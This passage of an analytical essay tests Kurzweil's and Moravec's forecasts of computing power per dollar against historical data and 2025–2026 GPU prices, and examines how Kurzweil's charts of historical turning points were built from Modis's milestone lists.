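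| Kurzweil (2001) | Doubling time | Nordhaus (2007) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | before the 1940s | about 23 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| around 2001 | 1 year | after 1980 | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus nearly agree about the decades after the Second World War but differ widely about the decades before it. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's growth rate of 3% a year implies little more than a threefold gain. Some of the gap may come from method, because Nordhaus counted interest, depreciation and running costs, while Kurzweil used purchase prices. Errors in the early data are unlikely to explain the rest, since estimates for the same early machine differ by at most a factor of three and the gap is roughly a factor of 2,000.

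Moravec's chart has a similar problem. He credited mechanical and electromechanical calculators with a thousandfold gain in speed over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus found that the best machines before World War II were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. He also recounted a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan.

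Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 may be a reasonable average, but it combines several nearly flat decades with the sudden arrival of electronic computers. Nordhaus's figures for the century seem to show a long flat stretch, a jump, and then rapid growth that sped up around 1980. Nordhaus saw no obvious further acceleration between 1980 and 2001.

Nordhaus found virtually no progress during the age of mechanical machines. This matters less for Kurzweil's 2023 date, which depends on the level and growth of computing around 2000, than for his law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil counted four changes of technology without growth slowing, but the early ones cannot show that exponential growth survives a change of technology. The later ones are better evidence, because Nordhaus found almost unbroken progress from one technology to the next after engineers adopted the modern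 computer design, and rapid growth well before Moore's 1965 article. But growth slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, a doubling time of about three years, and he could not explain why.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the shape of the curve with a different dataset. Its six series cover storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured with and without cost, and five of them reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting performances and compared four curves: a plain exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, a double exponential, and a power function that can go to infinity at a finite date. They ruled out the plain exponential in all six series because doubling times had become shorter.

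That result favours Kurzweil's view over a constant doubling time, but it does not confirm his formula. The power function scored worse than the broken exponential in five of the six series and better than the double exponential in four. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to rank the three. The curves lie close together over the century of data but separate widely afterwards, so the data give almost no help in choosing one for a forecast.

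### Moore's law and the length of a doubling

The microchip era has much better records, but researchers have disputed those too. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. He wrote that people had kept changing what it meant and had supported it by "selective choice of supporting data".

In 1965 Moore found that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chip available and predicted that its number of components would double every two years. By the 1980s people were saying that the number of transistors doubled every 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied the same figure to the power of processors and then to computing power at a fixed cost. These quantities can grow at different rates, because a chip with twice as many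 transistors may not run programs twice as fast, and its price can change too.

Tuomi also found a gap in Moore's 1975 evidence. Moore's latest example was a memory device that stored 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000, close to the 65,000 he had predicted in 1965. Larger chips and finer components accounted for a 640-fold improvement since 1959. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

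Kurzweil's choice of measure answers part of this criticism. His essay had already replaced transistor counts with speed per unit of cost, which includes improvements in design as well as smaller parts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* calls that choice "perfectly reasonable", because most people care about how much computing they can buy. Tuomi's history of changing definitions is therefore a stronger objection to careless uses of Moore's law than to Kurzweil's chart.

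The length of the doubling time matters more. The economist Arnold Kling, summarizing Tuomi's paper, wrote that the data tend to show slower doubling than the popular versions of the law, perhaps closer to every three years, and that the difference is very significant for forecasts like Kurzweil's. The following table starts from the formula's value for 2000 and holds the doubling time constant after that.

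| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 matches one brain (10^16 cps) | $1,000 matches all human brains (10^26 cps) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 14 months, the formula's rate for 2000 | 2026 | 2066 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2033 | 2083 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 2044 | 2110 |
| Doubling every 3 years | 2066 | 2165 |

Kurzweil's assumption that growth accelerates brings forward the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain by only three years, so a critic who rejects the double exponential but accepts his growth rate for 2000 would still put that date in the 2020s. Kling's three-year doubling time postpones it by more than four decades. For the computing power of the whole human race, the acceleration alone brings the date forward by 17 years. Nordhaus's growth rates for the years after 1980 are close to Kurzweil's and much faster than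 Kling's, which suggests that Kurzweil had described the recent past fairly well. In 2005 it was still unclear how long that pace would last.

### S-curves

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Modis argued that no natural growth stays exponential. In the logistic equation he used, growth depends on both how much has already happened and how much room remains.

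Modis estimated how much growth remained. An S-curve falls about 15% below the matching exponential once it reaches 13% of its ceiling. Growth below a tenth of the ceiling, he argued, is too small to affect society seriously. Kurzweil had said that many trends were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where they start to transform society. Modis took the knee to be at roughly 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so the trends could grow only by a further factor of 7 to 14, far too little for a singularity.

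This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on a subjective definition. Modis knew that an exponential has no knee, so he defined the knee as the moment of serious social impact, and he admitted that this was subjective. Computing has had serious effects at many levels of power. Someone who applied his rule in 1980, when personal computers were already on sale, would have expected at most another fourteenfold improvement. At the rate Nordhaus found for the years after 1980, computing per dollar passed that limit in about four years.

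Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Modis replied that the series itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil did not really deny this. He thought that matter and energy limit computing, but that nobody would approach the limit for a century or more. They disagree about how high the limit is, which neither the logistic equation nor the chart shows. Kurzweil's formula is hard to believe over the full century, because it implies that by 2100 $1,000 of hardware will have 10^32 times the computing power of the human race.

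Modis also made a forecast that can now be checked. He thought that the rush to join the internet had ended, with use at its ceiling of 72% of the population in the United States and close to it in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 68% of the world's population was online in 2024. Even if that included every resident of the United States and the European Union, more than 60% of people elsewhere were online, nearly twice his ceiling. Modis did not treat 33% as permanent, since he added that use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor. But the result shows that an S-curve fitted halfway through growth can be as misleading as an exponential, and a ceiling that gives way to a new wave of growth fits Kurzweil's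 answer.

Modis made a stronger criticism of how Kurzweil judged his fits. Kurzweil had called the growth of US output exponential because the points correlated almost perfectly with a straight line on a log scale, but almost any steadily rising series does that. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the same data and found that the S-curve's error score was about a third of the exponential's.

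Kurzweil's answer also depends on the next technology arriving on time and improving at least as fast as the last. Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason to expect this. He listed candidates such as nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing, but listing laboratory devices doesn't show how quickly they will become cheaper. The roboticist Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, agrees with both men that Moore's law would end, and considers it over after fifty years.

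The investor Steve Jurvetson's update of Kurzweil's chart, *moores law over 125 years* (2023), shows a different succession, from general-purpose processors to graphics processors and then to chips built for neural networks. All three are integrated circuits, so the design changed within Kurzweil's fifth technology, and the sixth has yet to appear on the chart. Chips for neural networks are also hard to compare with general-purpose machines because some of their advantage comes from specialising. The oldest machines present the same difficulty. Nordhaus pointed out that the 1890 census tabulator could count far faster than anything else of its day but could not subtract, multiply or divide.

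### Which technologies to plot

Kurzweil drew similar charts for computer memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of computers on the internet. He chose these from a much larger set, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, quotes the science-fiction writer Charles Stross on the maximum speed of transport, the curve a forecaster would probably have chosen around 1950. People then expected the great improvements of the future to come from faster travel, and hardly anyone had considered automating information. Stross thought the early part of the computing curve looked remarkably like the transport curve.

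Transport is an awkward case for the law of accelerating returns. As in computing, a series of technologies replaced one another, with trains overtaking horses, and propeller aircraft and then jets overtaking trains. For more than a century, anyone could have said that a new technology had always arrived when an old one reached its limit, but then airliners stopped getting faster. Critics have made similar points about nuclear power and drug discovery.

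Kurzweil's essay claims that the law "applies to all of technology", but transport contradicts this. He could defend a narrower claim, that information technology is special, and the six series that Nagy and colleagues studied give it some support, since storage and bandwidth accelerated along with computing. But if the law holds only for information technology, the long record of other inventions no longer counts as evidence for it, and the case for continued growth in computing has to rest on evidence from computing itself.

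## How the hardware forecasts turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil used their charts to forecast the dates by which $1,000 would buy certain computing speeds. Enough of the 2020s has passed to test those forecasts.

| Forecast | Speed that $1,000 buys | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 book | 2 × 10^16 cps | 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 book, appendix | 10^16 cps | about 2023 |
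| Kurzweil, 2005 book, main text | 10^17 cps | early 2030s |

The main-text figure comes from AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument. That figure is far more conservative than the formula in the appendix, which gives 10^17 cps in 2026 and about 10^19 in 2032.

Moravec's forecast has come true by many reasonable ways of counting, but not all. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2020 and 2023 failed by every reasonable way of counting.

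### One graphics card, many answers

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, have replaced general-purpose processors at the top of the hardware chart. The RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from 2025, is a good test case. It runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, but its rounding is then coarser. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while neural networks can run on 8 or even 4.

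The table divides the peak speeds NVIDIA lists for the card by each of two prices, $1,999 at launch and $6,599 in November 2026.

| Number format | Operations per second | Per $1,000 at launch | Per $1,000 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 8.2 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^13 |
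| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 8.4 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 5.1 × 10^14 |

The chip's sparsity feature skips multiplications by zero, so it helps only with networks that contain zeros in the right places. The highest speed in the table is about 2,000 times the lowest, for the same hardware.

At 32 bits, the usual format for desktop computers in Moravec's day, $1,000 buys about half of his target at the card's launch price, so the forecast fails. But his chart uses 1997 dollars, and US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then. Adjusted for inflation, the card's launch price is about $1,000, and the forecast just passes. Moravec priced complete computers, though. If the rest of the machine cost $1,500, the inflation-adjusted figure would drop to 6 × 10^13 and the forecast would fail again.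 With 16-bit numbers, the forecast passes even for the complete computer without adjusting for inflation.

The date of purchase matters too, because the RTX 5090 became more than three times as expensive after its launch, and a chart that plots each machine once, at one price, cannot show that. TechSpot (2026) found the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States at $3,500 in February 2026 and $4,900 in August, and attributed the rise largely to the card's AI performance and its 32 gigabytes of memory. The November price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, the 16-bit figure passes only after adjustment for inflation. Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* describes a complete Dell PC at $7,499.99, about the price of the card alone by then. Prices in Germany had started to fall by the end of November,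 according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026).

Moravec forecast a cheap machine, and a $6,599 card is not cheap. The smaller RTX 5070 is a more literal test. It performs 1.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, and it cost $549 at launch and $800 in August 2026. By that measure, $1,000 is enough to buy the computing speed Moravec forecast, but it may not also cover the rest of the computer.

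Kurzweil's dates were too early whichever of these choices is made. The most favourable count for the RTX 5090 uses 4-bit numbers, sparsity and the launch price of the card alone. Doubling the result for inflation gives 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second per $1,000, a third of what he expected by 2023, and NVIDIA's cheaper cards do only slightly better. At 32 bits, the RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of nearly 100, even after the same adjustment.

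Data-centre chips give a similar result. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures their speed in bit-operations, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. By its figures, NVIDIA's H100 cost $26,000 in 2025 and can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. The next table gives the speed per $1,000 for the H100, NVIDIA's newer GB300 and Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for neural networks.

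| Chip | 16-bit operations per second per $1,000 | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.4 × 10^14 | 0.8 × 10^14 |
| GB300 | 0.9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| TPU v6e | 2.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 |

These conversions are upper limits, because a chip may handle fewer bits per second in one format than in another. The prices exclude the server around the chip. The comparison also favors Google over NVIDIA, because Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit margin. Even if each bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the TPU would deliver only 3.6 × 10^15 per $1,000.

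### Whether the line held

An earlier check found that Moravec's chart was roughly accurate. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, estimated that computing cost about $3 per GFLOP (a billion operations a second), while Moravec's extrapolated line implied about $1 for that year. That is a small gap for a forecast made 18 years ahead.

The last machine Moravec plotted, the 1997 Gateway, gave 119 MIPS per $1,000. The RTX 5090, measured by its 32-bit speed and its launch price in 1997 dollars, gives almost 10^8 MIPS per $1,000 more. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled every 17 months on average over 28 years. That is very close to the 16 months in Moravec's own table for 1990 to 1997, and slower than the 12 months he quoted.

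The comparison overstates the trend because it starts with a complete general-purpose computer and ends with the peak arithmetic speed of a single component. Moravec distinguished between the two kinds of measure, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose computing. A GPU is far more flexible than a chess chip, and it suits the repetitive image operations on which Moravec based his brain estimate. But a program that cannot split its work into thousands of parallel pieces will run at a small fraction of the GPU's listed speed.

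Epoch AI's newest figures show that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Without an inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year. Three years is a short record, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips. But Epoch AI also calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 of 2016, which implies about the same doubling time over a longer period.

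An earlier Epoch AI study of GPUs found slower growth, with a doubling every 2.95 years for the top GPUs and every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used. Much of the disagreement among such estimates comes from the choice of chips and number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots only 32-bit speed, and warns that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. It also leaves out running costs, which are no longer trivial. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an RTX 5090 continuously at its full 575 watts for three years would cost about $2,270, more than the card's launch price.

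In Steve Jurvetson's update of Kurzweil's chart to 2016, the seven newest dots are all for NVIDIA products. NVIDIA's 2016 Titan X performed 11 trillion operations a second for $1,200, or about 9 × 10^12 per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 6.5 × 10^13 for that year, seven times as much, but a gap of that size is easy to miss on a log scale.

Much of the later growth came from computing with numbers that have fewer bits. Between the Titan X in 2016 and the RTX 5090 in 2025, 32-bit speed per dollar rose less than sixfold at launch prices, doubling about every three and a half years. If the RTX 5090's 4-bit speed is compared with the Titan X's 32-bit speed, the rise per dollar is ninetyfold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* attributes a large part of the RTX 5090's advertised gain to 4-bit arithmetic and finds that, like for like, the card is 27% faster than the one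 it replaced. Engineers cannot keep shortening numbers for long, because halving 4 bits twice leaves only one.

Kurzweil's own data show the shortfall. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists record-holders for computing per dollar from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e in 2023. The list omits the earlier calculators and tabulators whose figures Nordhaus had doubted. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds the 2023 entry about two orders of magnitude below the 10^16 cps that Kurzweil had forecast for that year, and notes that the new book gives no numerical forecast for the curve. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10^15 to 10^16 as the most likely range for 2045, which looks too pessimistic because, at Epoch AI's rate, $1,000 would buy 10^16 8-bit operations a second by about 2036.

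Computing power kept growing exponentially, but without the acceleration in Kurzweil's formula. From the formula's value for 2000 to the RTX 5090's 32-bit speed at launch, it doubled every 21 months on average, whereas the formula implied a doubling every 14 months or less.

### The brain level

Moravec did better than Kurzweil partly because he set a target a hundred times lower. The next table shows how much the assumed computing power of the brain matters. For values of 10^14 and above, it uses Epoch AI's average for data-centre chips at the end of 2025, converted to 8-bit operations, and extends it at the measured growth rate. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in that rate.

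| Brain level, operations per second | Estimate | When $1,000 buys it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec's retina figure, scaled by neuron count | about 2015, from Grace's prices | |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | around the start of 2025 | |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005; Sandberg | 2036 | 2034–2039 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, every neuron simulated | 2042 | 2039–2047 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, every connection simulated | 2053 | 2048–2062 |

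Each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power delays the date when a machine matches it by 5.6 years. Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones delays the date by 1.7 years, and counting 4-bit operations brings it forward by the same amount. Kurzweil's formula predicted that machines would reach his highest estimate, 10^19, in 2031, but at the measured growth rate they would reach it more than two decades later. Chip price records can be used to date when a machine reaches each estimate, but not to determine which estimate is right.

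Moravec also forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's memory, which he put at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that. Even counting its 2-terabyte drive, Dell's PC holds about a fiftieth of his figure. Memory should have its own trend line, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks memory size and bandwidth separately from computing speed.

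### Whether capable AI followed

AI systems that can hold a conversation and write working programs arrived in the 2020s, about when Moravec expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware. That match depends on the estimate used for the brain's computing power. If 10^12 is right, the hardware was cheap enough by about 2015, years before such systems existed. If 10^16 is right, the systems arrived more than a decade before the hardware would be cheap enough. The dates coincide only for an estimate near 10^14, and choosing that estimate because it fits would be circular.

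Moravec had expected AI to arrive only once a $1,000 machine could run it, but companies spent far more on hardware instead. The purchases that Epoch AI tracks total about $196 billion in 2025 alone. Falling prices still helped, because each dollar bought more computing, but a chart of speed per $1,000 doesn't show how much people are willing to spend.

Moravec was more accurate about how developers would use the machines. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples, after which makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now train and run their models in much this way. He suggested that the factory computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 operations a second, the factory computer would need about a hundred H100s, which would have cost $2.6 million in 2025. Companies train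 their largest models on many thousands of chips, so he greatly underestimated how large the factory computer would be.

Kurzweil also knew that hardware would not be enough, and AI Impacts quotes him calling it "necessary but not sufficient." By its account, he expected human-level software by the end of the 2020s because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models of brain regions. The leading AI systems instead learned mainly from text and images. Even if a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, as Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor it will, that would do little to support his reasons for choosing the date.

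Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected a year's production of computers to have a billion times the power of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why this would transform society if merely matching the power of all human brains, which he expected in the early 2030s, would not. The hardware is also far behind his schedule. His date depends on $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, but at Epoch AI's growth rate, $1,000 would not buy that many 8-bit operations per second until about 2092.

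### Kurzweil's wider record

Outside reviewers have scored Kurzweil's other predictions much lower than he did. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports assessments organised by Stuart Armstrong, in which volunteers from the LessWrong community judged 42% of 172 claims for 2009 true and 46% false, with the rest too vague to score. Many of the failed claims had come true by 2020. For 2019, the volunteers judged 24% of 105 claims true and 67% false. Kurzweil himself counted 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 as "entirely correct" and another 13 as "essentially correct". In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie argued that many of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were nearly impossible to disprove. For example, Kurzweil had said that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into users' eyes, and later defended this by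 saying that some such displays existed and he had never said they would be common. Rennie's criticism applies much less to the hardware forecasts, which specify a speed, a price and a year.

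## Fifteen lists of turning points on one log-log plot

Kurzweil took his dates from the price of computing, but he also argued that history as a whole is speeding up. To support this, he included three charts of "paradigm shifts" in *The Singularity Is Near*, all plotting each event's time before the present against the time to the next event, on log scales. In one set of data, the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms, is dated to 430 million years ago, and the next event, the first mammals, to 210 million years ago. The dot for the Cambrian explosion is therefore at 430 million years on the horizontal axis and 220 million on the vertical axis. The dot for the transistor is near the opposite corner, at 50 years ago, with the internet following 45 years later.

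### Where the events came from

"Countdown to Singularity" plots a single list of events that runs from early life to the personal computer. Kurzweil published its sources as *Chart Countdown to Singularity*. They include studies of fossils and human origins, an encyclopedia of science and technology, a pictorial history of the wheel and the Computer History Museum's timeline. These sources support the dates, such as a paper on rocks from Greenland for life more than 3.7 billion years ago, but they don't justify the choice of which events to plot. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that an earlier chart of this kind, in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, had no stated source.

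Kurzweil's other two charts use events that other people chose. One plots fifteen lists together as roughly 300 dots. The other plots 28 "canonical milestones", an average of thirteen of those lists. Both depend on data that Modis, the forecaster who later attacked Kurzweil's exponentials, had collected for a different purpose. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis claimed that all the data for the graphs in the book's first chapter came from two of his articles. That claim is too strong, because neither article is among the published sources for "Countdown to Singularity".

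### How Modis built the data

Modis wanted to measure how the complexity of the universe had grown. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then went looking for lists that other people had made. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used these thirteen:

| List | Events | Period covered, in years ago |
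|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | 47 | 15 billion to the present |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | 13 billion to 508 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | 3.5 billion to the present |
| University of Arizona website | 17 | 4 billion to the present |
| Paul Boyer, biochemist | 23 | 15 billion to 100 |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, physicists | 23 | 20 billion to 100,000 |
| Jean Heidmann's book *Cosmic Odyssey* | 12 | 15 billion to 400 |
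| UCLA symposium on the history of life | 18 | 4.6 billion to 2 million |
| Phillip Tobias, on human origins | 23 | 16 million to 5,000 |
| David Nelson, biochemist | 22 | 4.5 billion to 59,000 |
| Göran Burenhult's book *The First Humans* | 23 | 60 million to 35,000 |
| Johanson and Edgar's book *From Lucy to Language* | 14 | 4.4 million to 100,000 |
| Modis himself | 25 | 15 billion to 5 |

Modis gave the total as 302 milestones, but the lists in his appendix add up to 283. He included a list of his own, partly because he thought his research had prepared him to make a good one and partly because he needed twentieth-century events, which the other contributors had neglected. Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent him 25 milestones without dates. Modis supplied the dates and dropped the last two, which were in the future.

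To turn dates into complexity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. His complexity values are therefore the inverse of Kurzweil's "time to next event". By this rule, the milestone that groups the transistor with DNA and nuclear energy, with its gap of 45 years, added almost five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian explosion, with its gap of 220 million years. Modis had no separate measure of complexity to check this against, and he conceded that nobody had a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it.

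The assumption of equal importance is the weakest step. Modis defended it with Pareto's rule, by which 20% of milestones would account for 80% of all complexity. He argued that if a list includes only the top milestones, their importance is high on average and varies little. But in a true Pareto distribution, the same rule holds among the top milestones, so they would also be very unequal, with a fifth of them accounting for four-fifths of their combined importance.

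Modis then merged the lists by sorting every date into a histogram whose time buckets widen logarithmically towards the past. He chose the buckets so that each contained a single cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters became 28 canonical milestones, each on average a little under half as far from the present as the one before. Some of that regularity comes from the buckets, since wide ones in the distant past merge events that narrow ones would have separated.

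Averaging also gave some events implausible dates. In the version of the canonical set that Modis printed in 2012, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago instead of 65 million, which he attributed to averaging it with other events. The first hominids appear 28.5 million years ago, before the first orangutan, although his own list had put them at 6 million years ago, well after the orangutan. The milestone for the first mammals and dinosaurs, 210 million years ago, also includes "first use of tools".

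Other researchers have since treated the set as ordinary data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) calls it the "Modis-Kurzweil time series" and counts its dates back from 2020, whereas Modis counted from 2000. The milestone for modern physics, the automobile and aviation is still listed as 100 years ago, which moves it from 1900 to 1920. Twenty years is negligible for the Cambrian explosion, but it is a large part of the 50-year gap between modern physics and the transistor.

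### Faults in the lists

Sagan's is the only dated list by an independent author that runs from the Big Bang to the twentieth century, and many of the gaps between its events come from its format. His Cosmic Calendar compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents 41 million years and a second about 475. Sagan entered one development per day for much of December, so when Modis converted the calendar to years, he got nine consecutive gaps of 40 million years, from the start of the Cambrian period to the first mammals. The last seconds of the year gave ten consecutive gaps of 400 or 500 years, from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present. Modis knew about the problem, and Sagan seemed to him to be reporting what happened in each box of the calendar rather than following the spacing of the events.

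On Kurzweil's chart, these runs form flat rows of dots inside a sloping cloud. By itself, Sagan's list shows no acceleration over the past 4,800 years, a period that includes the scientific and industrial revolutions.

The Britannica and Arizona lists also err by including the present as their final event. On the Arizona list, the entry before "Us" is "Early Humans", two million years ago. A log axis has no zero, so Kurzweil's data place the present at one year ago, which gives early humans a gap of 1,999,999 years. For the same reason, Britannica's "Advent of modern humans" has a gap of 99,999 years. These gaps measure only how long ago the last real event on the list happened, so their dots fall on the chart's diagonal whichever event that was.

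The Tobias list also has an event at two million years ago, the earliest human brain of modern form, followed by a gap of 200,000 years. The two dots for that date therefore represent gaps that differ tenfold. This difference looks like ordinary scatter on a chart whose vertical axis covers more than eight orders of magnitude.

The lists also give different dates for the same events. *Homo sapiens* appears 100,000 years ago in Barrow and Silk, 200,000 in Burenhult, 500,000 in Tobias and 1.7 million in Nelson. The museum list puts anatomically modern humans at only 15,000 years ago, and Heidmann's dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while the others put it at about 5,000 or 6,000. Some of these are differences of definition, and others look like mistakes. Modis used the spread between lists to estimate his errors, but acknowledged that he had not properly accounted for widely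 different dates for the same event.

The charts are weakest at the recent end, where they are supposed to show history moving fastest. Apart from the present, five of the thirteen lists include nothing from the last 100,000 years. Only four dots on the fifteen-list chart represent events from the last 100 years, and all four come from Modis. His own list has gaps of 50 and 45 years. The canonical set has the same two gaps because no other list had events at those recent dates, so Kurzweil's chart shows each gap twice. No other list has a gap shorter than a century.

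### The charge of selective choice

In November 2000, several years before Kurzweil published the fifteen-list chart, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw him present a slide show of exponential histories in Atlanta. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was bound to wind down.

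His other example is closer to Kurzweil's method. Lanier listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The gaps between them shrink, as they do on Kurzweil's charts. If the civil rights struggle began with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the first three gaps are about 85, 59 and 35 years. Lanier, who grew up in the 1960s, recalled that moral progress had seemed headed for a singularity in about 1969, and that people were depressed when it did not happen. He thought the trend was real, but that real trends often run into limits or other trends, and that this can't be predicted from a list of past events.

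World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* criticizes "Countdown to Singularity" for including the personal computer but omitting aircraft, nuclear weapons and the Moon landing. This is a fair criticism of that chart, whose events Kurzweil picked himself, but it does not apply to the canonical milestones, which include the airplane, nuclear energy and Sputnik. The article's complaint that the chart leaves out art seems mistaken, since Kurzweil's sources include a study of the prehistoric "Venus" figurines.

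The biologist PZ Myers objected to the biological half of the chart. He argued that anyone who counts mammals and primates as milestones could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. A chart of cow ancestry would share Kurzweil's dots for the first few billion years, then continue through ever smaller groups to cattle, with no sign of a coming singularity.

One of the fifteen lists follows this pattern almost exactly. The engineer Richard Coren's "critical transitions" include the class of mammals, the superfamily of apes, the family of hominids, the genus *Homo*, archaic *Homo sapiens* and finally the subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before, so it cannot be older. Coren's dates for these six run from 175 million to 70,000 years ago. The dates are real, but their order depends on his decision to follow one branch of life and divide it more finely toward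 the present.

Kurzweil drew the fifteen-list chart to answer the suspicion that he had picked events to fit a line. It answers Lanier's charge fairly well. Sagan, the museum and Britannica were not promoting a singularity, yet the points from their lists slope the same way, so Kurzweil clearly did not invent the pattern.

But the lists are not all independent. Kurzweil added two to Modis's thirteen. One was Coren's, which a reviewer had brought to Modis's attention, and the other was the canonical set, which averages lists already on the chart. Modis counted only twelve of the fifteen as independent, because he had dated Boyer's events himself and the other lists had influenced his own. Two of those twelve, the Tobias and UCLA lists, come from the same symposium volume. Modis also admitted that some of his material was weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted online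 for his class.

The lists also share a point of view. Three of them are about human origins, so they naturally end with humans. Most of the compilers relied on the same fossil record, and all of them were looking back from the late twentieth century. If fifteen writers agree that mammals appeared about 200 million years ago, that confirms the date, but it is much weaker evidence that the first mammals and the steam engine are turning points of the same size. The charts depend on both the dates and the equal sizes being right. Writers who all tend to notice recent events and human ancestors will agree with one another without having measured the pace of history.

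Modis's comparison made the lists look more alike than they are. Before plotting them together, he rescaled them so that each contributed the same total complexity over the same period. This was reasonable, because a longer list has shorter gaps, but it removed differences in overall level. The close match in his figure is therefore evidence only for the slope.

### Two curves through the same points

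Modis used these data to argue that acceleration was ending. He numbered the canonical milestones from 1 to 28 and fitted two curves to the complexity each milestone added. One is an exponential that rises by a factor of 2.1 with every milestone. The other is the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve, which climbs in the same way at first, then peaks and declines.

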